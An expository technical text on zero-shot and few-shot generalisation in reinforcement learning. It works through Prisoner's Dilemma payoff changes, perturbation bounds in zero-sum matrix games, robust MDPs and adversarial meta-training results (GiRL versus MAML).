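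Research on zero-shot generalisation compares training methods. If method $\mathcal{A}$ turns training experience $D$ into a policy $\mathcal{A}(D)$, the problem is

$$\max_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[R(\mathcal{A}(D),M)\big].$$

The question in zero-shot generalisation is which training method produces the policy that earns the highest average reward on its first attempt at an unseen task. Kirk and colleagues define the objective for a single policy, but they describe the field's general aim as developing algorithms that do well on many such problems.

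For few-shot generalisation, the agent also has a record $H_k$ of $k$ earlier attempts at the same task:

$$\max_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[R(\mathcal{A}(D,H_k),M)\big].$$

The few-shot problem is to find the method that produces the policy that earns the most after $k$ attempts. The method also determines how the agent behaves during those attempts, so exploring well is part of the problem. If $k=0$, the record of attempts is empty and the formula is the same as the zero-shot one.

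| | What researchers start with | What they choose | What the agent can learn about the new game | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a fixed strategy | A policy and a list of changes | Only what to test | What it observes during play | Steady or high scores after the changes |
| Worst-case design | A set of possible games | The policy | What it observes during play | A high return in the worst game |
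| Zero-shot generalisation | Training tasks | The training method | What it observes during its first attempt, and sometimes a description | A high average return on the first attempt |
| Few-shot generalisation | Training tasks, and k attempts at the new one | The training method, including how the agent explores | The results of its k attempts as well | A high average return on the next attempt |

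### One game with two payoff tables

The two questions can have very different answers in the same game. For example, an agent might play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against Defector, with payoffs that are equally likely to be the default ones or those of change 5 from the tournament by Kejriwal and colleagues. Defector never cooperates, so only two payoffs matter. With the default payoffs, the agent gets 0 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With the changed payoffs, it gets 10 for cooperating and 6 for defecting.

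| Policy | Default payoffs | Changed payoffs | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 600 | 350 | 100 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Cooperate once, then choose by the payoff seen | 99 | 1,000 | 549.5 | 99 |
| Defect once, then choose by the payoff seen | 100 | 996 | 548 | 100 |
| Know the payoffs from the start | 100 | 1,000 | 550 | 100 |

Suppose a researcher tests the policy of always defecting against another defector, then changes the payoffs. The policy's score rises from 100 to 600, so it appears to benefit from the change. Its share of the points stays the same, because two defectors always split the points equally. But another policy could have earned 1,000 with the new payoffs. Neither measure shows this 400-point shortfall, because neither compares the policy with an alternative.

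A designer who cares only about the worst case would also accept always defecting. It earns at least 100 points, and no policy can guarantee more, because 100 is the most anyone can earn with the default payoffs. For an agent that can't see its payoffs, always defecting would average 150 points less than always cooperating, which would average 500.

An agent that can see its payoffs can be just as cautious while giving up very little of its average score. Defecting once and then choosing also guarantees 100 points, and it averages 548, which is 1.5 less than cooperating first. The worst-case formula gives this policy the same score as always defecting, although their averages differ by 198 points.

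Zero-shot generalisation here depends on training the agent to check its payoffs. Training on the default game alone would not do this. Cooperating in the first round of that game loses a point and never helps, so a successful training method would remove the habit. If training includes both payoff tables, the best policy is to cooperate once and then choose based on the payoff, which is the Bayes-adaptive ideal for this game.

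But then neither table is unseen. The agent can infer the payoff for defecting from the payoff for cooperating only because it knows that there are just two possible tables. With an unfamiliar table, it would have to try both actions. An agent that cooperates once, defects once and then keeps to whichever action scored more earns 99 points with the default payoffs and 996 with the changed ones, an average of 547.5. That average is 2 points lower, but the rule works with any fixed payoffs against Defector.

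Now suppose the agent gets one practice match before the scored match. Whatever it does in the practice match, it sees at least one payoff and can work out which table applies, so it averages 550 in the scored match. The practice match raises the average score by only half a point for an agent that can adapt during a match, but by 50 points for an agent that has to commit to one action for the whole match.

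### An adaptive agent can also be a fixed program

The policy that cooperates once and then chooses is a short program that doesn't change during the match, so by the usual definition it is a fixed strategy, just like always defecting. If an experimenter erased its memory after every round, the same program would treat each round as the first, cooperate throughout and average 500.

Some of the 30 strategies that Kejriwal and colleagues tested are adaptive programs of this kind. In the Axelrod library's source code, the strategy named Adaptive cooperates six times, defects five times, and then plays whichever action has earned more points. Against Defector, it would earn 94 points with the default payoffs. With the changed payoffs, it would earn 980 if the tournament software gave it the new table, so its average across the two would be 537.

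Adaptive's rule for adapting is flawed because it compares total scores, although a comment in the code refers to the highest average score. This favours cooperation, which Adaptive has tried one more time than defection. If cooperating scored 9 points per round and defecting scored 10, the totals after the trial period would be 54 and 50. Adaptive would then cooperate for the rest of the match, since each further round of cooperation only adds to the larger total.

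The tournament's three Q-learners also use the payoff table of the current match, according to Axelrod's code for them. After each round, a Q-learner updates its estimate of what its last move was worth with

$$Q_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(r+\gamma V),$$

where $r$ is the latest payoff, $V$ is the estimated value of the new situation, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The "arrogant" version has $\alpha=0.9$. If $V$ is zero, a payoff of 10 moves its estimate from 0 to 9 at once. The "hesitant" version has $\alpha=0.1$, so the same payoff moves its estimate only to 1.

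Whether an adaptive agent counts as fixed depends on what the researcher holds constant. A practical check is to run a strategy twice against the same sequence of opponent's moves, with different payoffs each time. Tit-for-Tat makes the same moves both times, but the strategy called Adaptive may not. A tournament that includes both therefore measures the robustness of unchanging behaviour for Tit-for-Tat and the success of an adaptation rule for Adaptive.

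### How much can a small change cost in a zero-sum game?

For some games, a short proof limits how badly an old strategy can do. In a matrix game, as *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) defines it, one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in that cell. If $A$ is the table and the lists $x$ and $y$ give the players' probabilities for each choice, the row player's expected payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$. The value of the game is the most that the row player can guarantee:

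$$v(A)=\max_x\min_y\ x^{\top}Ay.$$

A strategy that guarantees this amount is optimal. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the column player can also prevent the row player from getting more than this amount.

Suppose a change moves no payoff by more than $\varepsilon$, which gives a new table $A'$. An expected payoff is a weighted average of the numbers in the table, so for any pair of strategies it also moves by at most $\varepsilon$:

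$$\big|x^{\top}A'y-x^{\top}Ay\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Let $x^*$ be an optimal strategy for the old game. In the new game, it still earns at least $v(A)-\varepsilon$ against any opponent. The new value can't exceed $v(A)+\varepsilon$, because a strategy that guaranteed more than that in the new game would have guaranteed more than $v(A)$ in the old one. Putting these together gives

$$\min_y\ (x^*)^{\top}A'y\ \ge\ v(A)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ v(A')-2\varepsilon.$$

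The old strategy therefore guarantees an amount within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible guarantee in the new game, even though the player has learned nothing about the change.

The loss can be as large as $2\varepsilon$. Suppose a player can choose between two actions that each pay 5, whatever the opponent does, and always picks the same one. If that action's payoff falls to 4 and the other's rises to 6, each payoff has changed by only 1 (so $\varepsilon = 1$), but the player now gets 2 less than it could.

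The loss is often much smaller. In matching pennies, where the row player wins 1 point if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, showing each side half the time is optimal and the value is 0. Suppose two heads now pay 1.2, so $\varepsilon=0.2$. The old strategy averages 0.1 if the opponent always shows heads and 0 if the opponent always shows tails, so it still guarantees 0. To find the new optimal strategy, let $p$ be the probability of showing heads and set the two results equal:

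$$1.2p-(1-p)=-p+(1-p).$$

This gives $p=10/21$ and a value of $1/21$, or about 0.048. The old strategy loses that much per round, which is below the bound of 0.4.

Although two heads now pay more, the optimal strategy shows heads slightly less often than before, because the opponent has more reason to avoid heads.

More generally, if two heads score $1+t$ for some positive $t$, the new value is $t/(4+t)$. This approaches 1 as $t$ grows, so even if two heads scored a million points, the old strategy's guaranteed winnings would be no more than 1 point per round below the best possible guarantee. *Robustness of solutions in game theory* (Saona Urmeneta, 2025) gives algorithms that calculate the value and optimal strategies of a matrix game as functions of the size of a change.

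The same kind of guarantee holds in some games that never end. *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (Balachander, Guha and Raskin, 2020) studies games in which players move along the edges of a graph and collect the numbers on them. In the zero-sum version, a strategy that guarantees a long-run average of $c$ still guarantees at least $c-\delta$ if no number changes by more than $\delta$.

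### Why the bound says little about reversed payoffs

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the payoffs. Swapping wins and losses in matching pennies changes every payoff by 2, so the bound allows a loss of 4 points per round. But all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so no strategy could lose more than 2. Showing each side half the time is still optimal after the swap, so it loses nothing.

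A reversal can also greatly worsen the result that a fixed strategy guarantees. Two players who care only about finishing ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma are playing a zero-sum game in which the payoff is the difference between their scores. Under the default payoffs, a lone defector gains 10 points on the other player, so defecting is optimal. Under change 5, a lone defector falls 10 points behind. Always defecting therefore guarantees a difference of 0 per round under the default payoffs but only −10 under change 5, where cooperating guarantees 0.

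The loss is therefore 10 points per round, and the bound is 40. The bound is correct in both examples, but it doesn't show which reversal is harmless and which is harmful. For changes as large as most of those in the tournament, a researcher has to examine the particular game.

### Why other games can be fragile

The guarantee also depends on the players having opposite interests. Suppose each of two players can give the other 10 points or give nothing, and giving earns a bonus of 0.01 points. Giving is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both give and earn 10.01 points.

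Suppose a fee of 0.01 points now replaces the bonus. Giving is always the worse choice, so two players who maximise their own points both stop giving and earn nothing. No payoff has changed by more than 0.02 points, but each player earns 10.01 points less. The new game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 10, R = 9.99, P = 0 and S = −0.01.

*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) measures the size of a change in the same way, by the largest movement in either player's payoffs. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) uses an example of this kind to show that equilibrium payoffs can move by more than any fixed multiple of the size of the change. The old equilibrium is still approximately stable. In the giving game, a player who stops giving while the other continues gains only 0.01 points.

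Two players who always give, whatever the rules, would still earn 9.99 points each after the change. The collapse happens only if at least one player responds to the new incentives. In any game, if both strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff can't change by more than the largest change in the payoff table. A tournament in which nearly everyone ignores the payoffs can therefore make a strategy look much safer than it would be against opponents who learn the new rules.

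Balachander and colleagues give an example in which a leader announces a strategy and a follower then picks the best reply. The leader can go left or right. According to the leader's model of the game, going left is better because the follower's best reply then gives the leader 10 points, while going right gives the leader 8.

If the model can be off by up to 0.6 on each of the follower's rewards, the reply it predicts to "left" might really be worth 9.45 to the follower and the alternative 9.55. The follower would then choose the alternative, and the leader would get 0 instead of 10.

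The remedy is to plan for every near-best reply, not only the best one. If two rewards are each off by up to 0.6, the gap between them can be off by up to 1.2, so the leader considers every reply within 1.2 points of the best. Going left could then earn 0, while going right still earns 8, so the leader goes right. This strategy earns more than 7.4 in any game whose rewards are all within 0.6 of the model's, but it gives up 2 points if the model was right.

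In a stricter sense, robustness means that the same strategies remain an equilibrium after any small change to the payoffs. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies when this holds in games where players choose from a continuous range, such as the numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a player's payoff is the chosen number $x$. The best choice is 1, and adding a small term such as $0.01x$ to the payoff doesn't change it. If the payoff is instead $-(x-0.5)^2$, the best choice is 0.5, and adding $0.01x$ moves it to 0.505.

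Lotidis and colleagues prove that the robust equilibria are at corners of the range of choices, where moving away in any direction lowers a player's payoff at a definite rate. They measure a change in the payoffs by how much it alters their slopes, because a change that is tiny in size but very uneven can upset any equilibrium.

The equilibrium strategy in matching pennies doesn't stay optimal when the payoffs change, because raising one payoff moves the best probability from 1/2 to 10/21. Yet the old strategy hardly loses anything. Anyone who calls a strategy robust should therefore specify whether it remains optimal, its guarantee stays high or its actual score stays the same.

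### The price of planning for the worst

A robust Markov decision process applies worst-case planning to a task with many steps. In place of one set of rewards and transition probabilities, the designer specifies a range of possibilities for each state and action. The standard method then calculates the value of each state with

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{(r,P)\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

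The planner evaluates each action using the least favourable reward $r$ and transition probabilities $P$ in the range $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$, then picks the action with the highest resulting value.

Suppose a robot can either take a detour or try a bridge that works somewhere between 70% and 95% of the time. Crossing the bridge earns 10 points, failing to cross earns nothing, and the detour always earns 8. If the robot plans for the worst case, it values the bridge at an average of 7 points and takes the detour. If the bridge really works 95% of the time, the robot gives up an average of 1.5 points per trip. With a narrower range of 85% to 95%, it would take the bridge. The robot's choice therefore depends on the range, which someone has to set before knowing what will change.

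The method can also be more cautious than the designer intended. Suppose the bridge has three sections, and the robot knows that exactly one is icy but not which. The robot crosses an icy section safely 80% of the time and never slips on the others, so the bridge is worth 8 points whichever section is icy. But the equation uses the worst case for each section separately, which treats all three as icy. This gives a $0.8^3$, or 51%, chance of crossing safely and a value of 5.1 points. If the detour is worth 7 points, the robot wrongly takes it.

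The same assumption can make learning pointless. If the planner treats the payoffs in the game against Defector as uncertain in every round, cooperating is worth at least 0 points and defecting at least 1, so it always defects. Seeing a payoff of 6 doesn't change its choice, because it assumes the table could be different in the next round. An agent that knows the table stays the same throughout the match can earn 996 points with the changed payoffs, compared with 600 for the robust planner, and can do no worse than that planner with the default payoffs.

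### Training against an adversary

Restricting how much an imagined opponent can change can limit this caution. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats training as a game between an agent and an adversary that decides how often each task appears. Its framework, GiRL, has settings for how far the adversary can shift these frequencies, how many attempts the agent gets and which attempts count. Robust learning is the case with an adversary and a single attempt, while meta-learning has fixed frequencies and several attempts.

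The algorithm trains a policy with MAML, which searches for a starting point that a few updates can improve. It then searches for the task frequencies that are hardest for the policies trained so far and trains another policy on them. After several rounds, it has a set of policies and a probability of using each. One version starts each round with a new network, while the other continues training the same one.

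Yang and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary MAML on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to match one of 20 target speeds in one test and reach one of 20 positions on a circle in the other. For the three-shot and five-shot results, they fine-tuned each policy three or five times on a task before scoring it. The adversary then chose the mix of tasks on which the agent did worst.

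These are the average returns when no task could make up more than 30% of the mix, in training or testing. Higher numbers are better.

| Test | MAML | GiRL, new network each round | GiRL, same network throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, zero-shot | −77.5 | −46.1 | −29.7 |
| Speed, three-shot | −76.1 | −43.7 | −29.3 |
| Speed, five-shot | −61.6 | −43.6 | −32.3 |
| Position, zero-shot | 149.3 | 193.5 | 127.1 |
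| Position, three-shot | 158.7 | 198.3 | 128.4 |
| Position, five-shot | 143.5 | 197.3 | 132.8 |

On the speed test, both versions of GiRL did better with no fine-tuning than MAML did after five rounds of it. MAML gained 16 points from fine-tuning, while GiRL's scores barely changed. This suggests that adversarial training mainly improved the starting policies rather than how quickly they learned.

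Yang and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently beat MAML, but only the version with new networks did. In the position test, the version with one network beat MAML in only 7 of 27 comparisons across all settings. They suggest that it overfitted to earlier rounds. The averages come from only three training runs, and some varied widely. GiRL also trains a policy with MAML in every round, so it may have had more training overall.

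The agents were tested on the same 20 tasks they had trained on, and only the frequencies of the tasks changed. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can prepare for an unfavourable mix of familiar tasks. Yang and colleagues leave unseen tasks to future work.

### Is it only zero-shot evaluation under another name?

A sceptic could argue that testing a fixed strategy in a changed game is already a test of zero-shot generalisation. If the original game is the only training context and the changed versions are the test contexts, a policy's score under zero-shot policy transfer is its average return across the changed versions, and a fixed-strategy test records those same returns.

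Memory doesn't separate the two either, since a strategy that cooperates once and then chooses would count as a zero-shot policy if the match is one episode. Kirk and colleagues also count training on a single context as a possible test, although they found no examples among environments that researchers control only through random seeds. The HackAtari experiments match this single-context test almost exactly.

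The sceptic is right that the measurement can be the same, but the conclusions a researcher can draw from it depend on where the policy came from. If a training method produces several policies that do well in unfamiliar games, this is evidence that the method will work again. Tit-for-Tat is a hand-written rule, so its score is not evidence about any training method.

The choice of test games also affects the conclusion. In the game against Defector, suppose the changed payoffs apply with probability $q$. Always defecting then averages $1+5q$ points per round, and always cooperating averages $10q$, so cooperating is better only if $q$ is above 20%. A researcher could reverse the ranking by changing the share of games with changed payoffs, although neither policy responds to them. Cooperating once and then choosing stays within 1 point of an agent that knows the payoffs, whatever the value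 of $q$.

A high score in one changed game is weak evidence of generalisation, because a fixed strategy can sometimes earn the same score. An agent that always cooperates earns 1,000 points with the changed payoffs, as much as an agent that knows them. The agent that always cooperates succeeds because its only action happens to suit the new payoffs.

A researcher can rule out this kind of luck by calculating the best average score a policy could get without information about which game it is playing. With two equally likely payoff tables, that limit is 500. An agent that reliably averages more must be using information about the payoffs, whether it was told them or learned them during play. Adaptive would pass this test with an average of 537 if the tournament software gave it the new table. If it still judged its moves by the default payoffs, it would keep defecting after its first 11 rounds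 and average 359.
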